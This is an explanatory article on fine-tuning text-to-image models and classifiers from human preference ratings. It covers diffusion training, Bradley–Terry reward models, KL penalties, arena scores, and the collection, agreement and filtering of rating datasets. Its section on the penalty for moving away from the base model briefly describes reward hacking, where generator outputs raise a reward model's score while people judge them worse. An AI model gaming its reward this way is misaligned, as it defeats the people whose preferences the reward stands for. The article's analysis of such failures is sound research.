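# Aligning image generators and classifiers with human preferences through feedback: methods and evidence

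## How image models are trained and why people are asked to rate them

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. An image classifier takes an image and returns a label such as "tabby cat". Developers train both on very large collections of existing pictures, but this training doesn't measure whether people would like the generated images or would label pictures the way the classifier does. Many developers therefore show people images, collect ratings or comparisons, and use these to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data or a new objective. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model.

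### Making an image out of noise

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, generators that start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image appears. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the approach could produce high-quality pictures, and their training procedure is short enough to give in full. Take an image from the training set. Pick a step number $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000. Mix in the amount of random noise that belongs to that step: a trace at step 1, and so much at step 1,000 that almost nothing of the picture survives. Then give a neural network the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number, and have it estimate the noise. The loss, the number that training drives down, is the squared error of the estimate:

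$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, steps and noise.

To generate an image, the program runs the steps backwards, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate and adds back a little fresh randomness. Ho and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times per image. The rough structure of the picture forms first and the detail later.

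Running a large network that often on every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced it by first training a pair of networks that compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and expand it again. The noising and denoising happen in the compressed grid, and a single decoding pass at the end produces the pixels. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and cross-attention layers inside the denoising network combine each part of the half-finished image with the words most relevant to it, so the same starting noise produces a different picture when the prompt changes.

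Many newer generators use flow matching. Training connects a noise sample $x_0$ to a training image $x_1$ with a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $t$ here runs from 0 to 1. The network receives a point on the line and is trained to output the line's direction, $x_1 - x_0$. Many such lines pass close to any given point, so the network learns their average direction. To make an image, the program starts from noise and takes short steps along the directions the network outputs. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) treats flow matching as one form of diffusion model, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives both the older and newer versions from a learned field of directions that carries noise to images. For most purposes, "diffusion model" can cover both. However, the plain flow-matching sampler adds no randomness along the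 way, so a given starting noise and prompt always produce the same image. Fine-tuning algorithms that learn by comparing random variations therefore have to add some randomness back.

### What these objectives leave out

Both losses measure how well the network reproduces its training images. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, note that a single field of directions minimises the loss and that the training dataset determines that field. A perfectly trained model would therefore produce badly cropped snapshots about as often as they appear in the dataset. They do appear, because developers at this stage use huge, weakly curated collections to give the model as much knowledge of the world as they can.

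After initial training, the goals are vaguer: more beautiful images, better composition and more expressive lighting. McAllister and colleagues call this the "true reward" and observe that nobody can write it down as a loss function. Models can also fail at prompt faithfulness, which is how fully an image shows what the prompt asked for, regardless of how attractive it is. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), gives the example of the prompt "A dog without its tail". Most photographs of dogs show a tail, so a model trained on them will tend to add one.

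Classifiers have a different gap, in that their training usually treats all wrong categories alike. Developers fix a list of categories in advance (1,000 in the standard ImageNet benchmark) and train the network on labelled photographs to give the correct category as high a probability as possible. The usual loss depends only on that probability. If a photograph shows a spaniel and the network gives "spaniel" a 10% chance, the loss is the same whether the other 90% went to a similar breed of dog or to "teapot", even though most people would call the second mistake far worse.

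*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which doesn't need a fixed list of categories. CLIP has an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers that classifiers and search systems use, and a text encoder that does the same for captions. It was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training moves the numbers for an image and its own caption closer together and moves the $N^2 - N$ wrong combinations apart. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, which give about a billion combinations each. The trained model can classify a photograph by finding the category name whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. It matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known ImageNet classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that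 ResNet-50 was trained on.

CLIP's objective measures whether a caption belongs with a picture, so a dull photograph of a bridge and a superb one may fit "a bridge at sunset" equally well. The objective also never compares one image with another, so the distance between two photographs, which image search relies on, is a by-product. One way to study whether that distance agrees with human judgement is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two.

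### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual remedy comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train software for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or put into a formula, such as a good backflip. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A second network learned to score the software's behaviour in a way that predicted these choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the software by trial and error to raise its score, and contractors compared clips of the new behaviour.

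The second network reduced the amount of human feedback needed. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to review in full. With the predictor, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the software's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough for the backflip. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of numerical scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some of the tasks and just as useful for learning preferences.

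Images suit the method well, since few people can paint and nearly everyone can point to the better of two pictures. Liu and colleagues describe the standard sequence for diffusion models:

1. People compare images made for the same prompt. Each answer yields a preference pair: two images, one of which a person marked as better.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a model trained on human ratings that gives an image and its prompt a single score.
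3. They fine-tune the generator so that its images score higher.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, a recent large-scale example, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes over images from more than 100 generators. They combined it with automatic checks of prompt faithfulness and other properties to fine-tune two strong existing models. Some other methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the preference pairs. Image work also often omits the steady supply of fresh comparisons used in the 2017 design. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons kept the software from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, and a reward model fitted once to old images lacks that protection.

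To turn choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one image is preferred. If images A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a chance of about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the probabilities it assigns to people's actual choices as high as possible. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4 from one reward model can't be compared with a 4 from another. The formula also predicts near-unanimity when the gap is wide enough, but real raters make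 mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%.

A less obvious assumption is that all raters share one scale. Suppose half the raters always prefer the painterly image and half always prefer the photographic one. The fitted gap between the two images' scores is zero, just as it would be if no rater had a preference.

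### The penalty for moving away from the base model

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and it is reliable only on images like those it was trained on. During the generator's original training, every update pulls it towards real pictures. Fine-tuning on a reward removes that pull, and McAllister and colleagues point out that qualities the reward does not measure can then drift; a reward for legible lettering, for instance, may ruin the rest of the picture. The extreme case is reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises while people judge the images to be worse.

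The common safeguard is to charge the fine-tuned model for its distance from the base model. Developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(c,x)$ is the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$, $p_\theta$ gives the probabilities with which the fine-tuned model produces each image, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives the same for the base model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes the images that the fine-tuned model makes and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. It is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets the price of disagreement.

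The best possible solution to this trade-off multiplies the base model's probability for each image by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the base model makes two images equally often and their scores differ by 1, the ideal fine-tuned model makes the better one about 2.7 times as often at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. Variety therefore disappears quickly when the penalty is weak. An image that the base model could never produce stays at zero probability whatever its score, so fine-tuning under this objective mostly shifts probability among images the model could already make.

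For diffusion models, the exact divergence is impractical to compute because many denoising paths can end in the same picture. Some methods instead add up the divergence at each step, which gives an upper limit on the exact value. Liu and colleagues warn that the penalty can be too restrictive and hold back real improvement. This is unsurprising, since the formula penalizes good changes as well as bad ones. Developers can also combine several rewards or mix in some of the original training objective, but none of these measures fully removes the risk.

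### Reading an arena score

The simplest way to compare two finished generators is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's image to the other's. With dozens of models there are too many pairings to list, so public voting sites publish an arena score, a rating computed from many blind pairwise votes. The same gap between two scores always corresponds to the same win rate. The research group LMSYS opened *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a site for comparing AI text assistants, using the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. That December the site switched to the Bradley–Terry model because it had the complete record of votes and because most AI models, unlike chess players, do not change between matches.

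The arena scale is the Bradley–Terry scale in larger units. Design Arena, another voting site, defines a model's rating as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its fitted strength, and it follows that

$$\text{win rate of A over B} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(S_A-S_B)/400}}$$

| Gap in arena score | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 69 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

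Ban and colleagues report that their fine-tuning raised the score of FLUX.2-dev, a text-to-image model, from 1132.8 to 1202 on the Arena text-to-image leaderboard. With a gain of 69 points, voters should prefer the new version's image about six times in ten. A gap of 1 in a reward model's score corresponds to about 174 arena points, so this gain corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. The margins of error on the two arena scores are 14 and 13 points, and if the errors are independent, the win rate is between 57% and 62%. That is a clear gain, though a visitor who tried only a handful of prompts might well miss it.

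### Who does the judging

A win rate also depends on who voted. The weakest evidence comes from the training annotators, the people whose ratings were used to train the reward model. If they like saturated colours, the reward model will give saturated images high scores, the generator will produce more of them, and the same annotators will approve. Their approval confirms that the optimisation worked as intended, but not that anyone else shares their taste. A model judge, an AI model that compares two images in place of a person, has much the same weakness if it was trained on similar ratings.

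Newly recruited raters are outside evaluators, meaning people who judge a model's outputs but supplied none of the ratings it was trained on. Using them is an improvement because the habits of particular individuals can no longer explain the result. But the developers usually still write the instructions and choose the prompts, and they may recruit from the same pool of paid workers, so tastes shared by the whole pool could still explain it.

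When the public votes blind, developers no longer make most of these choices. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how this works on Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and the site picks two models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" before seeing their names, so a model's reputation cannot sway the vote. Arena's public rankings exclude votes from visitors who chose the models themselves. Success in these votes means that an improvement holds up on prompts and standards the developer did not choose.

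A public vote can draw on the same group of people whose preferences trained the model. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on 5 million votes cast by visitors to Arena between April 2025 and June 2026, and the scores for the fine-tuned models come from the same site. Some people may well have voted at both stages. Even if none did, the reward model had learned the taste of Arena's visitors, so the 69 points are weaker evidence of what other people prefer than the phrase "blind public vote" suggests.

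Asking members of particular communities, such as people who share a culture depicted in the prompts or a profession that needs the images for its work, can reveal preferences that a general vote averages away. Their tastes may be rare among both the annotators and the general voters, so if they prefer the fine-tuned model, that preference is harder to attribute to tastes the model learned in training. In a general vote, a new model would win 60% of comparisons even if a tenth of voters always preferred the old model, as long as the rest chose the new one two times out of three.

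## How human ratings of images are collected

People who collect ratings to train a reward model must decide how many images to show at once, what to ask about them, whom to ask and which answers to discard. The large public datasets differ on all four points, which affects what a reward model learns to score highly.

### What raters see and what they are asked

The simplest design shows two images and asks which is better. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application for people who wanted to generate images. A user typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the losing image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, showing two images with the option of a tie kept users more engaged and produced more agreement than showing four images, or two without that option.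 The paper's experiments used a version of the dataset with 583,747 training comparisons from 4,375 users. The application had logged 968,965 comparisons in total when the paper appeared.

These users judged pictures they had requested themselves. Someone who types "a castle in fog" already has some castle in mind, which a paid rater would have to guess.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired paid raters through an annotation company and gave them a longer job. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts written by users of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, with four to nine images for each. A rater worked through each prompt in three stages:

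1. Assign the prompt to a category and flag it if it is unclear or offensive.
2. Score every image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, for prompt faithfulness and for fidelity, meaning whether things have the shape they should (Spider-Man has two legs). Tick boxes for specific faults, such as malformed bodies or blur.
3. Drag the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

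The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores. Two months of rating produced usable answers for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 preference pairs. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairs because one ordering of six images yields up to 15. However, these pairs are not independent, and misjudging one image can make as many as five of them wrong. The tick boxes also recorded faults in the generators of the time, with raters marking body problems in 21% of the images.

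In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had raters rank images without scoring them. The training part of their dataset, HPD v2, has 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one rater, which gave 645,090 pairs. The test part has 400 larger groups, each ranked by ten raters, which gave another 153,000 pairs. The images in a group came from different generators, and some groups included a real photograph. Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts as plain sentences. About 15% of the original prompts name the same artist, Greg Rutkowski, and many combine contradictory styles, so a rater can't tell whether an image matches the prompt.

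Raters who rank images must decide where to place an attractive image that ignores the prompt, and the instructions largely made that decision for them. Xu and colleagues told raters that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than prompt faithfulness. Wu and colleagues told theirs to rank a clean, attractive image above a distorted one even if the distorted one fits the prompt better, and to choose the image that fits the prompt better when two are about equally appealing. In one of their examples, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", raters should rank a tidy cat with elf ears above a badly deformed alternative. Some of the preference for polished images that a reward model learns from these rankings therefore comes from the instructions rather than from the raters' own tastes.

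The successor dataset, HPDv3, has a similar tilt. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) returned to simple pairs and had 9 to 19 people judge each one. They asked raters to weigh detail, artistry and several other qualities, not just how well an image matched the prompt. The dataset has 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images, including high-quality photographs. It also includes 331,955 images from the commercial generator Midjourney, whose users had already picked their favourites on Discord.

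HPDv3++, the dataset that accompanies *HPSv3++* (2026), has separate ratings for prompt faithfulness and aesthetics. Raters saw six images for a prompt and picked the best and the worst for faithfulness, then did the same for aesthetics. If they couldn't separate the images on one criterion, the developers dropped the group for that criterion only. This left about 95,000 faithfulness pairs and 117,000 aesthetic pairs. Aesthetics included anatomy, physical plausibility and signs of AI generation as well as composition and colour, and raters could not pick an image with a clearly broken structure as the best.

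All six images came from one generator, Qwen-Image. This matters because fine-tuning by reinforcement learning compares several images from the same model, and a reward model trained mostly on pairs where a strong generator beat a weak one has had few such comparisons to learn from.

A benchmark from the data-collection company Rapidata is the clearest example of how much a question's wording matters. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) used 282 prompts to compare four generators of that year. They collected 26 votes per comparison on each of three questions: which image people preferred, which looked more plausible, and which fitted the caption better. Voters saw the prompt only for the caption question. They were outside evaluators and did not see the generators' names.

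Flux.1 ranked first on all three questions (preference, plausibility and fit with the caption), but the order of the other models changed. Stable Diffusion 3 came last on preference but second on plausibility. DALL-E 3 came last on plausibility and a close second on fit with the caption. Asking raters only which image they preferred would not have revealed these differences.

### Marking faults instead of picking winners

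Even with separate questions, a comparison doesn't show which parts of the losing image are flawed. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Liang and colleagues asked raters to mark the regions of an image that look implausible or contradict the prompt, and the words in the prompt that the image leaves out or misrepresents. If the prompt asks for a red umbrella and the image shows a blue one held in a six-fingered hand, the rater marks the hand, the umbrella and the word "red". The dataset, RichHF-18K, covers about 18,000 generated images, and Liang and colleagues used it to train a model that predicts such marks for new images.

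*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that more detailed labels make a better reward model only in some cases. The researchers started with about 5,000 images that people had rated from 1 to 4 for use as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide, with nine people rating each image. They averaged these ratings into one score per image and trained two kinds of reward model to predict it.

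One kind of model learned the score directly. The other first learned up to twelve attributes and then combined them in a weighted sum. Eight attributes described the image, such as whether it was distorted, photorealistic or funny, and four described whether it matched the prompt's objects, adjectives, actions and relations. The direct model predicted people's scores for new images better. It was also much cheaper if every label costs the same, because a twelve-attribute model needs twelve labels for each image. The detailed labels could help in a second, artificial experiment, where Collins and colleagues set the target themselves and so knew exactly which attributes mattered.

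This experiment is weaker evidence against Liang and colleagues' approach than it first appears, because its attribute labels came from PaLI, an AI model that answers questions about images, rather than from people. PaLI's mistakes may explain some of the shortfall. The weighted sum may also contribute, since it can't represent a fault that ruins an image however good the rest of it is. Averaging the ratings also combines three purposes for which people want different pictures, and the attributes that matter for a phone background may not matter for a slide deck. The safest reading is that detailed labels help when they capture what people's preferences depend on, and nobody has a complete list of those attributes for ordinary images.

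### Who the raters are

Wu and colleagues described their raters in unusual detail. They hired 57 contractors, 32 women and 25 men, of whom 50 ranked images and seven checked the work. Only seven of the 57 were 35 or older. None had specialised training in art appreciation, and the rankers earned 20 yuan (about $3) an hour. If the 50 rankers shared the training groups evenly, each supplied nearly 13,000 of the preference pairs, so one person's tastes could noticeably affect the data. Wu and colleagues list the small number of raters as a limitation of their dataset.

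Nearly all the raters for the ImageReward data (95.8%) had at least a college-level education. They worked with machine translations of the prompts into Chinese, and Xu and colleagues advised them to look up unfamiliar artists and references to Western culture in a search engine. A rater who has just learned an artist's style from an image search probably judges it differently than the person who wrote the prompt would.

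HPDv3 used a larger group of raters from a Chinese crowdsourcing platform. According to the supplement to *HPSv3*, 88.95% of them were aged 18 to 40 and 56.13% were women, and they included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues present the age range as an advantage because, they say, it captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers", but only about one rater in nine was under 18 or over 40.

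HPDv3++ is harder to assess because *HPSv3++* describes the task in detail but gives no figures for the number of raters, their ages or their backgrounds. Pick-a-Pic recruited its users through posts on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, so they were people who already wanted to make AI images in early 2023. Wu and colleagues object that recruiting users anonymously makes bias hard to study. They also found that under 5% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts appear more than 50 times, but these prompts account for 34.9% of its entries.

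The Rapidata benchmark's two million votes came from 144,292 people in 145 countries, about 15 votes each. They voted inside mobile apps, with questions and prompts translated into their phone's language. Each session had at most three tasks, and those on preference or plausibility took 12.5 seconds on average.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen call the benchmark "truly representative", which is too strong. Both work for Rapidata, whose service the paper promotes. Compared with the world's population, their sample overrepresents Africa and underrepresents North America and, to a lesser degree, Asia. It leans young, and a large share of voters either described themselves as neither men nor women or didn't state a gender. People who answer questions inside mobile apps may also differ from everyone else in ways that a breakdown by continent doesn't show.

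Still, no small group of people could dominate this result, which can't be said of HPD v2. The drawback is that voters decide quickly and have no stake in the picture. The study also used the votes to rank finished generators in 2024, so it doesn't show whether a reward model trained on such a crowd would score images differently from one trained on a few dozen contractors.

### How developers check the work

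Some checks test only whether a rater is paying attention. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who answered unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the application at once. Rapidata mixed in questions with an obvious answer and made anyone who answered too quickly wait five seconds. Even screened raters may answer too quickly. In two examples from HPDv3, people took about 10 and 6 seconds on average, but one person answered in under a second.

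Other checks test whether a rater agrees with other people. Xu and colleagues tested applicants and rejected those whose answers differed too much from the researchers' and from other raters'. Inspectors then double-checked every annotation. Ma and colleagues asked 20 professional artists to label 600 pairs and admitted raters who matched the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set.

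Only about 0.6% of people who guess would pass the artists' test. But a careful person whose taste matches the artists' on 65% of pairs would pass only 12% of the time, compared with 63% for someone who matches them on 80%. A test of agreement therefore removes careful people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

Wu and colleagues handled this better. Their applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and checkers compared the top choices with their own. Applicants who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices adequately. Wu and colleagues hired 61% of applicants and kept checking at least a tenth of the work. Talking to each applicant is practical with 57 people, but it would hardly be possible with 144,292.

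### How often raters agree

The published agreement figures look comparable but measure different things.

| Dataset | What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Two raters | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | Two of the researchers | 71.2% |
| Pick-a-Pic | An outsider's guess and the user's own choice | 68.0% |
| HPD v2 | Two raters | 78.1% |
| HPD v2 | One rater and the raters' average ranking | 85.0% |
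| HPDv3 | "Convergence" among the raters of a pair | 76.5% |

For Pick-a-Pic, the outsiders were friends and colleagues of the research team, who tried to predict which image the user had chosen. They earned half a point when either the guess or the user's answer was a tie. Random guessing scores 56.8% under this system, so 68.0% is a modest result. The HPDv3 figure uses a different measure. On that measure, Ma and colleagues report 59.9% for HPD v2, far below the 78.1% in HPD v2's own paper, so HPDv3's 76.5% can be fairly compared only with the 59.9%.

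Agreement rates between raters limit how well any reward model can do. Suppose a fraction $p$ of people, at least half, prefer image A to image B. Two people chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, the chance that both pick A or both pick B. A reward model gives the same answer for everyone, so it does best by always picking A, which matches a random person with probability $p$. More data or a larger network can't raise this limit.

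To get from an agreement rate $a$ to a ceiling on accuracy, one has to know how disagreement is spread over the pairs. If every pair is equally contested, solving $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$ gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling is $a$. Real datasets fall between these two cases, so the ceiling is between 65% and 78% for the ImageReward data and between 78% and 87% for HPD v2. The 85.0% match between one HPD v2 rater and the average ranking is within the HPD v2 range.

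A reward model can predict people's choices better than another person can without having better judgment. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their data, matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, which they describe as superhuman. A person guessing what someone else will choose is influenced by their own taste, while a model trained on the choices of thousands of people can learn what most of them like. Kirstain and colleagues also note that the people guessing didn't know what the user had in mind.

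In the ImageReward paper, Xu and colleagues report that a rater matched the majority of raters only 53.9% of the time, less often than two raters matched each other. This is unexpected, because a majority should match an individual at least as often as another individual does. The agreement study covered only 40 prompts and 778 pairs, and the handling of ties may have contributed to the result, so the other ImageReward figures are probably rough too.

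Agreement between raters depends heavily on which images they compare, so the gap between 65.3% and 78.1% doesn't prove that Wu and colleagues had better raters. In HPD v2, raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor, version 1.4. The ImageReward images all came from Stable Diffusion, and raters agreed on them at almost the same rate, 65.3%.

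Comparisons among one generator's images also matter most for fine-tuning, and the accuracy achievable on them may be well below reward models' accuracy on mixed test sets. HPDv3++ partly avoids the problem by keeping only the best and worst of six images, where the difference should be largest. It discards the other 14 pairs, including those between images of similar quality.

### Discarding labels that machines dispute

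Developers can raise agreement after collecting ratings by deleting the labels that cause disagreement. Ma and colleagues trained their reward model, HPSv3, on only those newly rated pairs with a confidence score of at least 95%. The supplement to *HPSv3* lists about 652,000 such pairs; the other 870,000 training pairs came from older datasets and from the choices of Midjourney users. The confidence score is not simply the share of votes, since one example has eight of nine raters on the same side and a confidence of 98%, but the rule favours pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. A pair that divides people 70 to 30 would rarely qualify, so the new ratings give the reward model little direct evidence about which images divide people.

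HPDv3++ uses two models to filter its human labels. After people label the image pairs, the developers run each pair through HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about images. They discard a label only if both models disagree with it, a rule they call conservative. The collection shrank from 309,000 pairs to 212,000, but the developers also removed bad prompts and duplicates, so it is unknown how many pairs the filter removed.

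The rule surely catches real slips, such as a click on the wrong image, but it can't distinguish them from votes that reflect a minority taste. Suppose 70% of people prefer image A and 30% prefer B, and each judge independently picks A three times out of four. The rule then removes 56% of the votes for B and only 6% of the votes for A, so B's share of the remaining votes falls from 30% to 17%. If the two judges always give the same answer, B's share falls to 12.5%. Independence is an optimistic assumption because HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, an earlier model from the same family as the other judge.

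How much this matters depends on what raters are asked. Whether a picture contains the five apples the prompt asked for has a right answer, so if two judges disagree with the rater, that is decent evidence that the rater miscounted. But when raters are asked a question of taste, such as whether a muted watercolour is more beautiful than a glossy render, HPSv3 reflects the preferences of earlier raters, and those preferences help decide which new ratings are rejected. The earlier raters include the HPDv3 crowd, nine-tenths of whom were aged 18 to 40.

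The filter could distort the faithfulness labels as well. HPSv3 produces one overall score, and many of its training labels came from raters who were told not to judge by the prompt alone. When a new rater marks the plainer of two images as more faithful, HPSv3 may well score the prettier one higher, and the label then survives only if Qwen3-VL agrees with the rater. Such cases are the main reason to ask about beauty and faithfulness separately. The test pairs went through the same filter, so a reward model's accuracy on them overstates how often it would match the raters' original answers.

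The discarded labels could show how serious the problem is. If they are spread evenly across raters and kinds of image, they are probably mistakes. But if the filter repeatedly discards certain raters' labels on the same kinds of image, it is removing those raters' preferences. Checking this requires a record of who gave each label, and not every dataset has one. Wu and colleagues, for instance, did not track which rater made which choice in HPD v2.

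## Reward models that predict which image people prefer

Developers rarely build a reward model from scratch. They start from a network that can already relate pictures to text, attach a small scoring layer if it needs one, and train it on preference pairs. For each pair, the program runs the network once per image with the same prompt, which gives the winner's score $r_w$ and the loser's score $r_l$. The loss is

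$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}\right)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the rater's choice. It is 0.69 when the two images score equally, 0.13 when the preferred image scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so badly mispredicted pairs change the network most.

A label records which image a rater preferred, but not why. If preferred images tend to have stronger colours, the network can lower its loss by giving more colourful images higher scores, even when raters chose them for other reasons. Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images when training the Arena reward model, to make such shortcuts less useful.

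### From BLIP and CLIP to vision-language models

ImageReward, the reward model that Xu and colleagues trained in 2023, is built on BLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images. Cross-attention layers combine the image and prompt features, and a few added layers turn the result into a score. The model quickly overfitted its training pairs, which made it less accurate on new ones. Xu and colleagues got the best accuracy by freezing 70% of the transformer layers, which kept the weights in those layers fixed during training.

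Increasing the training set from about 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%. Replacing BLIP with CLIP while training on all 8,000 prompts lowered accuracy to 63.0%, so the choice of pretrained network mattered about as much as the eightfold increase in data.

PickScore, from 2023, uses CLIP without an added scoring layer. The score is the inner product of CLIP's outputs for the prompt and the image, multiplied by a learned constant. Kirstain and colleagues handled ties by training the model to give each tied image a 50% chance of being preferred. They also gave less weight to each comparison from a frequently used prompt. Training took under an hour on eight GPUs.

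Also keeping part of CLIP's original objective, by contrasting each preferred image with images from other prompts, lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.2%. The finished model often picks a more attractive image than CLIP does, sometimes one that is less faithful to the prompt.

HPS v2 has the same design as PickScore, but Wu and colleagues trained it on their own HPD v2 rankings and updated only the later layers of each encoder. They chose the training settings based on accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, so the model's reported accuracy on that set is somewhat inflated.

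HPSv3 (2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that takes images as well as text). Ma and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version, trained all of its weights on 1.5 million pairs, and added layers that output two numbers instead of one.

### How HPSv3 allows for doubtful labels

The two numbers are a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$. HPSv3 treats an image's score as a draw from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores the two images might have:

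$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \iint \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}\; \mathcal{N}(r_A \mid \mu_A, s_A)\; \mathcal{N}(r_B \mid \mu_B, s_B)\; dr_A\, dr_B$$

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. Suppose A's mean is 2 points above B's. With no spread, A has an 88% chance of being preferred. If both images have a spread of 2, the chance falls to about 73%. The wider spread cuts the loss from 2.1 to 1.3 when the rater picks B, but raises it from 0.13 to 0.32 when the rater picks A. A wide spread therefore lowers the average loss only for images on which the labels often contradict the model. With a wider spread, a few mistaken clicks distort the means less.

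The spread can't change which image the model favours, because the model gives image A a better than 50% chance of being preferred exactly when A has the higher mean. It can improve accuracy only by leading to better means during training. When Ma and colleagues trained the same network with each loss, the new loss raised accuracy over the ordinary one from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3, so it explains little of HPSv3's advantage on recent images.

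### Accuracy on new images and on new raters

The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model picked the image people preferred. The figures come from Ma and colleagues, except those for the newest model, which come from *HPSv3++*. Bold marks the main dataset each model was trained on. The last row repeats the human agreement figures for the same datasets.

| Reward model | Built on | ImageReward data | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
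|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | – | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | **65.1** | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6 | **70.5** | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | **83.3** | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | **76.9** |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | **86.7** |
| One person predicting or matching another | – | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 | – |

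The bold figures come from tests on new images but not new raters. For example, Kirstain and colleagues removed the test prompts from PickScore's training data but kept other comparisons by the users who wrote those prompts. The HPD v2 test set includes images from five generators that were absent from training, but the same team of contractors ranked both the test and training images.

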